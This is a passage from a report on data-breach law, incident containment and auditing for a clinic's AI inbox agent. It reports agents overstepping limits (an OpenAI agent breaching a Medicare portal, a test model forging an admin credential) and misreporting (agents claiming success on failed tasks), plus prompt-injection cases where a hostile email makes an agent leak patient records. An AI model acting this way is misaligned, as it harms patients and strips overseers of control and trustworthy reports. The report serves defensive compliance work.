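The clinic can keep two logs. The main one contains the fields in the table, with references to messages and reports instead of their content, and the clinic could keep it for six years. The other contains the full text, encrypted. Two named people can open it, each access is logged, and the program deletes the text after 90 days unless an investigation is under way. As a result, the clinic may not be able to explain an incident discovered after four months. It could still reconstruct most of what the agent read, provided the records system keeps old versions of documents.

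### What counts as a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being accidentally or unlawfully destroyed, lost or altered, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. A breach can therefore happen without an attacker. An organisation can also infringe the GDPR without a personal data breach, for example by keeping data too long.

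Under HIPAA, a breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The duty to notify covers unsecured PHI, meaning PHI that encryption or destruction has not made unreadable to unauthorised people. Encryption seldom removes this duty when an agent causes the breach, because the records system decrypts the data before sending them to the agent.

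HIPAA presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise. It must consider at least four factors:

- the nature and extent of the PHI, including how easily someone could identify the patient
- the unauthorised person who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

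A good log is valuable because the burden of proof is on the clinic. Suppose an intruder used the agent's shared key, which can open the records of all 9,000 patients. If the log shows that the intruder opened only one record, the clinic has to write only to that patient, but without a log it may have to write to all 9,000.

| Recipient of the notice | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, from the vendor | Without undue delay | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most |
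| Authority | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| Patients | Without undue delay, if a high risk is likely | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most |
| Media | No general duty | Within 60 days, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state |

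These deadlines are current as of December 2026. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limit reports to breaches likely to cause a high risk, but it is not law. Some US states have shorter deadlines than HIPAA's.

### When the clock starts

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, and weekends count. According to the EDPB, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, and it may investigate briefly first. If a processor discovers the breach, the controller normally becomes aware when the processor tells it, so the clinic's contract should require the vendor to report breaches within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

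HIPAA's 60-day limit for reporting a breach runs from the day the breach is discovered. That is the first day someone in the organisation's workforce, or someone legally acting as its agent, knows of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. An AI agent is neither a member of the workforce nor a legal agent, so an entry in its log doesn't start the 60 days by itself. But if the monitoring system raised an alert on Friday and nobody looked until Wednesday, HHS could well argue that a diligent clinic would have known on Friday.

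### A hostile email extracts a record

On Friday 6 November at 18:10, an email makes each clinic's agent send one patient's results to an unknown address. Neither clinic has installed the recipient check yet. On Monday at 09:00, a receptionist notices the address and calls the vendor. On Tuesday at 11:00, the vendor confirms that the results went to a stranger.

This is a breach under both laws. All four HIPAA factors support that conclusion, because the data are sensitive and include a name, the recipient is an attacker, the attacker has the file, and nobody can recover it. The US clinic discovered the breach on Monday at the latest, so it must write to the patient without unreasonable delay and no later than 8 January 2027. It must also report the breach to HHS by 1 March 2027.

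The Spanish clinic can argue that it became aware on Tuesday, which gives it until Friday at 11:00 to notify the AEPD. If the receptionist could already see on Monday that the address belonged to a stranger, the deadline is Thursday at 09:00, and the clinic should work to that deadline. The GDPR lets it report what it knows first and add the rest later. The risk to the patient is high, so the clinic should also tell the patient promptly.

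### The agent sends a file to the wrong patient

The laboratory has filed another patient's report under Elena's name. She asks for her results, the report passes every check, and the agent sends it to her. She phones to say it isn't hers.

This is an unauthorised disclosure under the GDPR even though nobody attacked the clinic, and the same mistake in the US would be an impermissible disclosure under HIPAA. A cholesterol result that Elena deletes after seeing the wrong name is less serious than an HIV result that she reads in full. The Spanish clinic might reasonably decide that the cholesterol result is unlikely to pose a risk, and record the breach without reporting it. A US clinic would find it harder to avoid notifying the patient, because it would have to show a low probability that the data was compromised, even though the recipient had opened the file and had no professional duty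 of confidentiality. HIPAA has an exception for recipients who could not have retained the information, which would cover a sealed letter that came back unopened.

A receptionist who attaches the wrong file has usually made an isolated mistake, but a fault in how the agent or the laboratory's system matches names could recur. If that is the cause, the clinic should check every document sent since either system was last changed. If 500 or more patients were affected, HIPAA would require the clinic to report the breach to HHS sooner.

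### The agent reads records it did not need

The agent opens the files of 14 patients with the surname García to book an appointment for one of them. The only data that leaves the clinic is the text that the model provider processes under contract.

If the permissions allowed the search, the Spanish clinic has broken the data minimisation principle, but it probably hasn't had a personal data breach, since no security measure failed. If a fault bypassed the limit of one patient per message, the access was unauthorised and the clinic should treat it as a breach. The risk to the 13 other patients is low as long as their details don't appear in a reply or in the agent's memory, so an entry in the breach register will normally be enough.

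HIPAA is less settled here. HHS says that a use of PHI beyond the minimum necessary may be a breach and that the organisation must assess it. One exception covers unintentional, good-faith access by a workforce member or another person acting under the clinic's authority. An agent isn't a person, and it is unclear whether the exception extends to software that such people run, so the US clinic should do the four-factor assessment rather than rely on the exception. No person saw the extra files, and the model provider has a business associate agreement with the vendor, so the clinic can probably show a low probability of compromise if the log supports this.

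### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft had a similar fault in early 2026. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that stops software such as Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them, but Copilot Chat summarised some of them anyway. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes this to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes appear to have stayed protected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, which dates the discovery to January and the fix to February.

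Microsoft told the news site ITPro that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is a strong point because the emails were the user's own, and it would matter a lot in a HIPAA assessment.

That doesn't settle the matter, because a company that sets such a policy wants to keep the text away from the software, no matter who is using it. If a hospital doctor had drafted a confidential email about a patient, Copilot could have processed it against the hospital's instructions. Under the GDPR, the hospital would have to consider whether the failed policy was a security measure and whether the access was therefore unauthorised. The hospital would probably need only to record the fault, not report it, unless someone else had received a summary containing confidential text.

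The hospital would also need to know which emails were involved. A mailbox log would be little help because Copilot reads mail with the employee's own access rights. A record of the emails Copilot used for each summary would identify them.

### Containing an incident

In a conventional incident, containment usually means disabling an account or disconnecting a computer. Containing an agent takes more steps, because the text that misled it may still be in places it reads.

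1. *Stop outgoing actions.* The vendor switches off the tools for sending documents and replies in the surrounding program. Telling the agent to stop is not containment, because the hostile text can still outweigh the new instruction. If nobody knows how far the problem extends, the vendor stops the agent altogether and staff take over the 400 daily messages.
2. *Cancel access.* The clinic revokes the agent's tokens and consents and replaces its keys.
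3. *Save the evidence.* The vendor suspends the automatic deletion of full-text logs and asks the model provider to keep its copies.
4. *Remove the text.* Staff quarantine the hostile message and search for copies in the agent's memory, the search index and the queue of unfinished tasks. Otherwise the agent may read it again the next day.
5. *Look for leftovers.* An agent may have created files, scheduled tasks or new logins. During one of OpenAI's test runs, a model found signing-key material left by earlier agent activity and used it to create an administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
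6. *Search for other victims.* The vendor looks for the same passage and the same recipient at all 300 clinics.

Containment also covers data that have already left the clinic. The clinic can ask Elena, but not an attacker, to delete the other patient's report and confirm the deletion in writing, which counts towards the fourth HIPAA factor.

If the clinic stops the agent, patients may wait longer for an answer about symptoms. As a fallback, the clinic can use a setting that lets the agent sort messages and pass them to staff, but not open records or send anything. It should test this setting before launch.

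### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server run its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

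| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

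OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the same assessment "at this stage" in September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he later described the direct implications as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

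OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed the records of billions of agent runs, and might never have known about it without them. The delay also matters for how long the clinics keep their logs, because a company that deleted its full-text logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine by 12 August.

Even if the GDPR had applied, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had a reporting deadline, because no personal data seem to have been involved. If the agent had taken patient records, the duty to report the breach of the portal would have fallen on Services Australia as the controller, and its 72-hour reporting period would have started between 11 and 15 September. HIPAA likewise places its duties on the organisations that hold the PHI. Neither law has a general rule that a company must warn a stranger whose system its agent has broken into.

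Australia may now introduce a duty to report AI incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider making it mandatory to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour within a set time. The government has announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly".

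At 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. A vendor's warning to the clinic could also go unread, particularly if it went to the inbox that the agent handles. The contract should name a person and a telephone number for incidents, with a deputy for holidays. The clinic can test this by having the vendor send a practice alert on a Friday evening and noting when somebody responds.

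## Testing controls when behaviour varies and models change

In a SOC 2 Type II examination, the auditor judges from a limited number of tests whether each control worked throughout the period. This works well for people and ordinary software, but the same number of tests supports a weaker conclusion about an agent because its behaviour varies. Changing the model can also make earlier results irrelevant.

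### How auditors test a control

Auditors have four main procedures. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial reporting controls at companies listed in the US, ranks them by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. For the clinic's recipient check, they would look like this, from weakest to strongest:

- *Inquiry.* The auditor asks the vendor's engineer how the check works.
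- *Observation.* The auditor watches the engineer submit a request that the program should refuse.
- *Inspection.* The auditor reads the code, the settings and a selection of log entries.
- *Re-performance.* The auditor submits a request for a doctor whose referral is closed, and compares the result with the rule.

SOC 2 auditors use the same procedures. Linford & Co, a SOC 2 audit firm, quotes AICPA guidance that inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control works.

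The recipient check is fixed code, so one correct run for each kind of case is good evidence of how the next run will behave. The PCAOB allows what it calls benchmarking, in which auditors rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control if the control has not changed and the company still manages program changes, access and computer operations well. They also have to consider the data the control depends on, such as the table of rates used in an interest calculation.

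The model's decision to request a document doesn't qualify for benchmarking, because the agent may handle the same message differently from one day to the next even if the vendor changes no files. The auditor therefore has to estimate how often the decision is wrong.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks *n* of the agent's messages at random and finds that it handled all of them correctly. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time:

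(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The last column applies each limit to 146,000 messages, which is 400 a day for a year.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 16,500 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 7,100 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1,450 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 146 |

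These are upper limits, and the agent's actual failure rate may be far lower. But an auditor who has seen only 25 correct messages can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the messages at random from the kind the agent will continue to receive, and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. It also assumes that the failure rate stayed the same throughout, which means nobody changed the model or the instructions. Finally, it assumes that the auditor recognises every failure, which is hard when an agent sends a correct-looking document that the patient never asked for.

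Audit samples are usually near the top of the table. For populations of 250 or more, Linford & Co starts with 25 items and aims for at least 90 per cent confidence. If it finds a deviation, it extends the sample to 40, and after a second one to 60. After a third, it concludes that the control isn't working. These extensions make a weak control more likely to pass. A control that fails one time in ten would pass a single sample of 25 about 7 per cent of the time, but about 12 per cent with the extensions.

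The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is stricter about this. Its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of federal agencies, tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before they extend a sample, and not to use the standard tables to evaluate the larger sample. The manual's smallest sample for a control is 45 items. If auditors find no deviations in those items, they can be 90 per cent confident that the control's failure rate is below 5 per cent. For some tests of legal compliance, the manual uses 58 items and 95 per cent confidence.

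A limit of 5 per cent is reasonable for a missing signature on an invoice, since other checks may catch the error. If the inbox agent sends 40 documents a day, a 5 per cent error rate would mean two wrong documents every day.

A Type II period can also include several versions of the agent. If the vendor used four versions during the year, a sample of 25 messages contains about six from each, and six tests without a failure only rule out failure rates above 39 per cent. GAO lets auditors treat several locations as one population if their controls belong to one overall system, and asks them to consider how uniform the controls are. By the same reasoning, an auditor could combine the vendor's 300 clinics if they all run the same version, but should sample different versions separately.

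The vendor could run 3,000 tests of its own, but they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. For failures as serious as sending records to strangers, the clinic needs a much lower rate, which it can realistically get only from fixed code. Statistical tests are better suited to errors that staff can correct, such as a wrong appointment length.

### Results that change from run to run

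Testing each message repeatedly shows whether the agent handles it correctly every time or only on some runs. But 60 messages run 50 times each don't count as 3,000 independent tests, because they still cover only 60 situations.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as small rounding differences when a server processes many requests together.

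Their score for consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while success in four runs out of five gives only 0.36. All the models scored low, and overall reliability improved much less over two years than accuracy did. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also caused failures in many models, although they coped well with technical faults such as tool timeouts.

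The clinic's vendor should therefore include several wordings of each request in its tests, since patients won't phrase them the way its engineers do. The vendor also needs to check the tests for errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Their study used only one agent design for each set of tasks and didn't cover attacks.

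More recent models also vary. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of 50 professional tasks five times with each of five models. The share of tasks whose result moved between pass, partial and fail ranged from 18 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also examined 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, by newer models including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In 68 of these cases, at least one of the five runs failed. By contrast, the professional tasks' grading programs always gave the same verdict when run five times on the same output.

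The consistency measurements were also unstable. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, including the same 50, Sonnet's results varied on only 25 per cent of tasks. Both sets of tasks were meant to be hard, so an agent that moves appointments should be more consistent than Sonnet was in these runs.

The study also gives auditors a reason not to accept an agent's own report as evidence. Sediqin and colleagues compared the agents' closing messages on 97 tasks with the results of rerunning the graders. Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success on 17 tasks and Sonnet 4.6 on 55. If the inbox agent reports that it sent a document, the auditor should check the mail server's log.

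### Why random samples miss attacks

Even a very large random sample would reveal little about hostile messages, because it would contain few of them. Suppose ten of the clinic's 146,000 messages in a year are attacks. A random sample of 60 has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including at least one. A sample of 2,995 would still miss all ten about 81 per cent of the time.

An attacker also chooses messages deliberately and can keep trying. If an agent independently resists each attack 99 per cent of the time, the probability that it resists 100 malicious emails is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who sends 100 emails therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

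The 63 per cent figure assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts meet neither condition. A model that refuses one email will probably refuse an identical copy, so repeated attempts may succeed less often than the formula predicts. The screen-control tests of Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern, because the success rate after 200 attempts was well below the near-certainty expected from independent attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

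Adversarial testers therefore look for a message that works, and they produce a list of weaknesses with the effort each one took to find, not a failure rate. Similarly, GAO says that when auditors in an ordinary audit deliberately pick suspicious items, they can't project the results onto the items they didn't test. A vendor that reports "no successful attacks in 500 attempts" should also state who the testers were, how long they had, whether they could adapt their attacks, and which safeguards were on.

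Researchers have tried to derive firmer guarantees. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a procedure for certifying systems against attackers who adapt, which avoided false assurance only because it certified nothing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on the risk that an agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test. Changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified number.

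The clinic can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the limits outside the model. The vendor replaces the model with a short script that behaves like a fully hijacked agent. The script requests another patient's record, a document for a closed referral, a web address that isn't on the approved list, and a 61st document in one day. The surrounding program should refuse every request. Because that program is fixed code, the result will hold until someone changes the code or its settings. An auditor can repeat the test in an afternoon. The test can't cover harmful requests that the rules permit, so the vendor still needs people to attack the complete agent.

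EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* argues that an annual penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, is no longer enough. EY recommends combining continuous automated tests of exposed systems, periodic tests by skilled people, exercises that also check whether staff notice an attack, and a separate assessment before a significantly changed system goes live. EY wrote this about software vulnerabilities in general, but the last recommendation matters most for agents because they change often.

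### What counts as a change

SOC 2's criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". ISO 27001's Annex A control 8.32 requires change management procedures for information systems and the facilities that process information. HIPAA requires a new evaluation when operational or environmental changes affect the security of PHI. The GDPR requires organisations to test security measures regularly and to review the impact assessment at least when the risk changes.

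It is better to classify an edited instruction by whether it can affect how the agent handles anyone else's messages. None of these texts mentions prompts or models, but a vendor would be wrong to treat the edit as mere content for that reason.

| Event | Is it a change? | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, because it can affect every decision | All regression tests, adversarial tests and a staged release |
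| Edited instruction | Yes, even if only one sentence is different | All regression tests |
| New tool | Yes, because it adds actions and perhaps a recipient | All regression tests, tests of its limits and the clinic's approval |
| New memory | Yes for a new type of memory or a rule for all patients; no for an entry in one patient's store | Regression tests for the former, automatic checks for the latter |
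| New documents to search | Yes for a new collection or a procedure the agent follows; no for a patient's letter | Regression tests for the former, the usual limits on untrusted content for the latter |

CC8.1 explicitly mentions data, and the PCAOB's rate table shows that auditors already treat some data as part of a control. If the clinic adds a document stating that referrals remain valid for two years, the agent may start to offer different appointments even though no code has changed. A letter from Elena's hospital should affect only her requests. If it could affect another patient's, the separation between patients has failed, which is a security problem.

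Memory needs particular care because the agent may write to it. If the agent can store a rule such as "offer three slots" for all patients, it can change its own procedures without approval. The vendor should have the agent put proposed rules in a queue for an employee to test and approve.

This classification could generate a lot of paperwork, so the response to each change should depend on its risk. The clinic can approve routine updates to its opening hours in advance, with one automatic test to check that the agent gives the right times. Even a short edit to the instruction about releasing documents needs the full set of tests.

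### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. For the inbox agent, the vendor could invent 200 messages covering appointments, documents, symptoms, requests for erasure and known attacks. It should add a test after every incident, such as the one with Elena's former psychiatrist. Each test specifies permitted and forbidden tool calls, because the wording of a good reply will vary.

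The vendor then runs every test several times on both the old version and the new one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes two measures that suit this comparison. One is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of several runs. The other is the number of tasks that enter or leave the group the agent always solves. The second measure is useful because a new version that fixes ten kinds of request and breaks ten others can have the same average score as the old one.

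*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail. Detecting a fall of ten percentage points in a success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing the fall. Detecting a one-point fall would take roughly 100 times as many runs. At 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios, a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if the runs are complex and cost $5 to $15 each.

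The inbox agent should be much cheaper to test. Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three scenarios, took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. Stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent. Bhardwaj is an independent researcher testing his own tool, so a vendor should check that reduction on its own agent.

Some failures should block a release whatever the other results are. The clinic shouldn't accept a version of its agent that books appointments better but sometimes sends one patient's results to another. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes an index that combines scores for an agent's behaviour, context, compliance and governance. A critical failure, such as a prohibited use of a tool, caps the total below the level for release, and missing evidence also blocks release. Bousetouane's company,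 ProofAgent.ai, developed the index, so its validation is not independent, but the blocking rule still makes sense.

### Pinned versions, staged release and rollback

A pinned version is an exact model version that the vendor selects by its full identifier instead of a general product name. Pinning prevents a planned replacement from taking effect before the vendor is ready, such as in the middle of testing. It doesn't make the agent deterministic, and the provider may still change its servers or safety filters.

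Logs from one model are a poor guide to how its replacement will behave. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged runs. It reproduced none of the runs, although the original model reproduced all of them. The vendor therefore has to test the new model afresh, even though a different sequence of steps isn't necessarily worse.

In a staged release, the vendor exposes a few clinics to the new version before the others.

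1. *Invented messages.* The vendor runs the regression and adversarial tests.
2. *Silent running.* The new version processes real messages alongside the old one. The surrounding program lets it read records within the usual limits, but only logs its requests to book or send anything. Patient data then goes to the model twice, so the contract has to allow this.
3. *Three clinics.* The new version goes live for a week, and staff there approve every document.
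4. *Thirty clinics, then all 300.* The vendor expands only if the results meet limits that it set beforehand.

Three clinics together receive 1,200 messages a day, so they reach 2,995 in about two and a half days. Those messages support the 0.1 per cent limit only if someone checks every one, which would take about 50 hours at a minute each, and finds no failures. An absence of complaints isn't enough. Similarly, the PCAOB says that auditors of accounts can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors elsewhere and have to test it directly. The three clinics should also differ in size and type of patient, because results from three small practices would be weak evidence about a hospital department.

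To roll back to the previous version, the vendor has to restore the model, instructions, tool list and search index together, since old instructions may not work with new tools. The vendor should also remove rules and summaries that the faulty version wrote to memory. Rollback can't recall documents the agent has already sent, which is another reason to have staff approve documents in the first week.

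### When the provider changes the model

A provider may retire a pinned version after giving notice. The vendor's contract with the provider should allow enough time to test a replacement, perhaps 60 days, and each clinic's contract should require the vendor to pass the notice on. If the replacement fails the tests, the vendor can change the instructions, restrict the agent's tasks or move to another provider. Another provider would be a new sub-processor, so the clinics would have to approve it first.

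An unannounced model change is harder to deal with. Bhardwaj gives the hypothetical example of a support agent that routes 93 per cent of tickets correctly on Monday and 71 per cent on Wednesday, after the provider updated the model without telling anyone. The company learns of the problem from customer complaints.

The vendor can look for such changes by running the same 50 invented messages every night. Suppose the agent normally fails 1 per cent of these tests, and the vendor sets an alarm for four or more failures in one night. If the tests are independent and equally difficult, a false alarm will occur about once every 20 months. If the failure rate rises to 10 per cent, the alarm has a 75 per cent chance of going off on the first night and a 94 per cent chance of going off within two nights. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent could go unnoticed for weeks, so the vendor should also compare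 monthly totals.

When the alarm goes off, the vendor should switch the agent to its sorting-only fallback. It then checks the version identifier, asks the provider what has changed, and runs the full regression tests. If the old version is still available, the vendor goes back to it. Otherwise, it treats the new version as an emergency change and doesn't restore the booking and sending tools until the tests pass. The vendor also needs to find out when the change took effect and review the documents sent since then. Its SOC 2 auditor will want to see these steps in the change records, even though the vendor didn't start the change.

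### Continuous monitoring

Compliance software already collects evidence throughout the year. Bandara and colleagues describe how products such as Vanta and Drata connect to a company's cloud and identity systems, retrieve settings on a schedule and match them to SOC 2 or ISO 27001 requirements. This replaces collecting screenshots by hand, which typically took more than 100 hours per audit. But they point out that an agent's risk also depends on its behaviour, which a vendor can assess only by active testing. Their own design relies on metadata, so it doesn't remove the need for active testing.

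*AspisAI* (Cyrille, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system that encodes 26 requirements from ISO 27001, the GDPR and two other frameworks as rules a program can check. One rule, under Article 32 of the GDPR, requires encryption of at least 95 per cent of the relevant data. When tested on a simulated energy company that encrypted 85 per cent of this data, the program reported partial compliance and named the missing item. It matched the expected result in all 11 evaluations and found all three gaps that the researchers had planted.

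The same researchers wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers, so these results mainly show that the program works as intended. The program also found two real gaps in Prometheus, an open-source project. Further tests showed that it accepts evidence that a company has declared but not proved. If the recipient check is marked as on in the vendor's file, the program would record compliance without sending a test document. None of the 11 evaluations involved an agent's behaviour.

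The clinic can replace sampling with monitoring wherever a rule can decide whether something went wrong. Every night, a separate program can compare all 40 outgoing documents with the patient files and open referrals. This covers the whole population, so there is no sampling error. Any mismatch is a failure of the recipient check.

No rule can determine whether a patient really wanted a document, so a member of staff should also read 60 randomly chosen cases a week, which takes about an hour. If nothing changed and staff found no failures in 50 weeks, the clinic would have 3,000 cases and an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.1 per cent. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, each version gets only about 780 cases and the limit is nearly 0.4 per cent. The clinic should start a new count with each version and read more cases in the first few weeks after a change.

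## How auditors and standard setters are adapting

A SOC 2 auditor who examines the inbox agent in December 2026 can ask the vendor for its regression tests, list of model versions and attack test results. The 2017 criteria don't specifically require any of these, so the value of a report on an agent depends more than usual on the accounting firm that wrote it.

### SOC 2 examinations under the present criteria

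Accounting firms are fitting AI into the criteria they already have. Baker Tilly's guide *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* suggests access controls on model code and datasets, logs of the model's behaviour, and a version record for every model change. It covers outside AI suppliers under the existing criteria on third parties.

The auditor first has to find out where the company uses AI. The accounting firm KPMG points out that companies now use it in their services, software development, monitoring and controls. If the vendor has a model approve requests for access to its servers, the auditor has to test that model as a control, even though the clinics never use it.

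Auditors can also draw on guidance from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose internal control principles underlie much of the Trust Services Criteria. In February COSO (2026) published voluntary guidance on generative AI that lists prompt-based manipulation, model drift and frequent configuration changes among the risks. For software that carries out tasks by itself, it recommends simulating changes before they go live and documenting the expected sequence of steps so that deviations can be spotted, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*. For instance, the vendor could write down that the agent always checks for an open referral before it sends a document.

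Because each firm chooses its own tests, two clean reports on similar agents can mean different things. Suppose one auditor inspects 25 tickets for model and prompt changes and confirms that a manager approved each. Another runs a script that imitates a hijacked agent, confirms that the recipient check stops it, and reads the findings of an outside team that attacked the agent. Both can conclude that the controls operated effectively. A clinic can see the difference only in the list of tests and results, which is often the longest section of the report and the one people read least.

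### The AICPA's draft criteria

In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on criteria to replace its 2017 set. Umesh reports that the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some, adds requirements in neglected areas and makes the wording more consistent. It also has new points of focus on seven AI subjects. The examples on the right apply these points to the inbox agent.

| Subject of the new points of focus | What an auditor could examine at the vendor |
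|---|---|
| AI governance | Who approved the launch, and who can switch the agent off |
| Model monitoring | The nightly test messages, and what staff did after each alarm |
| Prompt manipulation | Whether a scripted hijacked agent can get a document past the recipient check |
| Data poisoning | Who can add documents or rules that affect every patient |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | Whether patients can tell that an agent wrote a reply |
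| Management of training data | Whether patients' messages end up in a training set |
| Automated decisions | Whether the agent can refuse or postpone an appointment |

This list omits an agent's tools and permissions, although they determine how much damage a manipulated prompt can do. The access criteria already cover permissions in general terms, so an auditor who considered them together with prompt manipulation would have most of what the clinics need. Checking only the filters would miss limits on tools and permissions, which are more reliable protection.

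The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments on proposed new Trust Services Criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. A vendor whose audit period is the calendar year might therefore issue its first report under them in early 2029. If the vendor replaces its agent's model every three months, it will have done so about nine times by then. The clinics could use the contract to ask the vendor to adopt the criteria early.

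The AICPA is also reorganising its work on AI. On 2 December it put Amy Pawlicki, the vice-president who had presented the draft criteria, in charge of coordinating that work (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*).

### What a point of focus can compel

A company's controls have to materially meet the criterion, but they don't have to address every point of focus under it, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains.

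Suppose an auditor examines the vendor under the new criteria and finds no control against prompt manipulation. The auditor can't report a failure just because one point of focus has no matching control, but the point of focus is a reason to raise the matter, and the vendor needs a reasoned answer. The auditor could accept, if true, that the agent only suggests replies for staff to send, so a manipulated prompt can do little harm. But the inbox agent sends documents by itself. If nobody at the vendor had considered prompt manipulation, the best-known risk, an auditor would find it hard to conclude that the vendor had properly assessed its risks.

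The clinic may never see that answer. A SOC 2 report lists the criteria, the controls and the tests, but it doesn't have to list the points of focus that management considered irrelevant. The clinic should ask the vendor for its response to each AI point of focus, including a reason for any that no control addresses.

A separate criterion on prompt manipulation would be stronger, since an auditor would have to modify the opinion if a vendor didn't meet it. But the AICPA has a reasonable argument for using a point of focus instead. The criteria also apply to payroll firms and data centres that have no agents. The AICPA can revise points of focus without changing the criteria, as it did in 2022, and attacks on agents will probably change faster than a list of mandatory criteria could.

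### The draft on system descriptions

On 17 November the AICPA opened another consultation, this time on the criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria determine what management must tell readers about the system.

The current description criteria date from 2018. They require management to describe the services, the main commitments to customers, and the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. Management must also disclose certain incidents, the suppliers whose controls it relies on and, in a Type II report, significant changes during the period. A report by Prog Leasing (2026), an American lease-to-own company, uses typical wording for the description's purpose, which is to give readers information that may help them assess "the risks arising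 from interactions with" the company's system.

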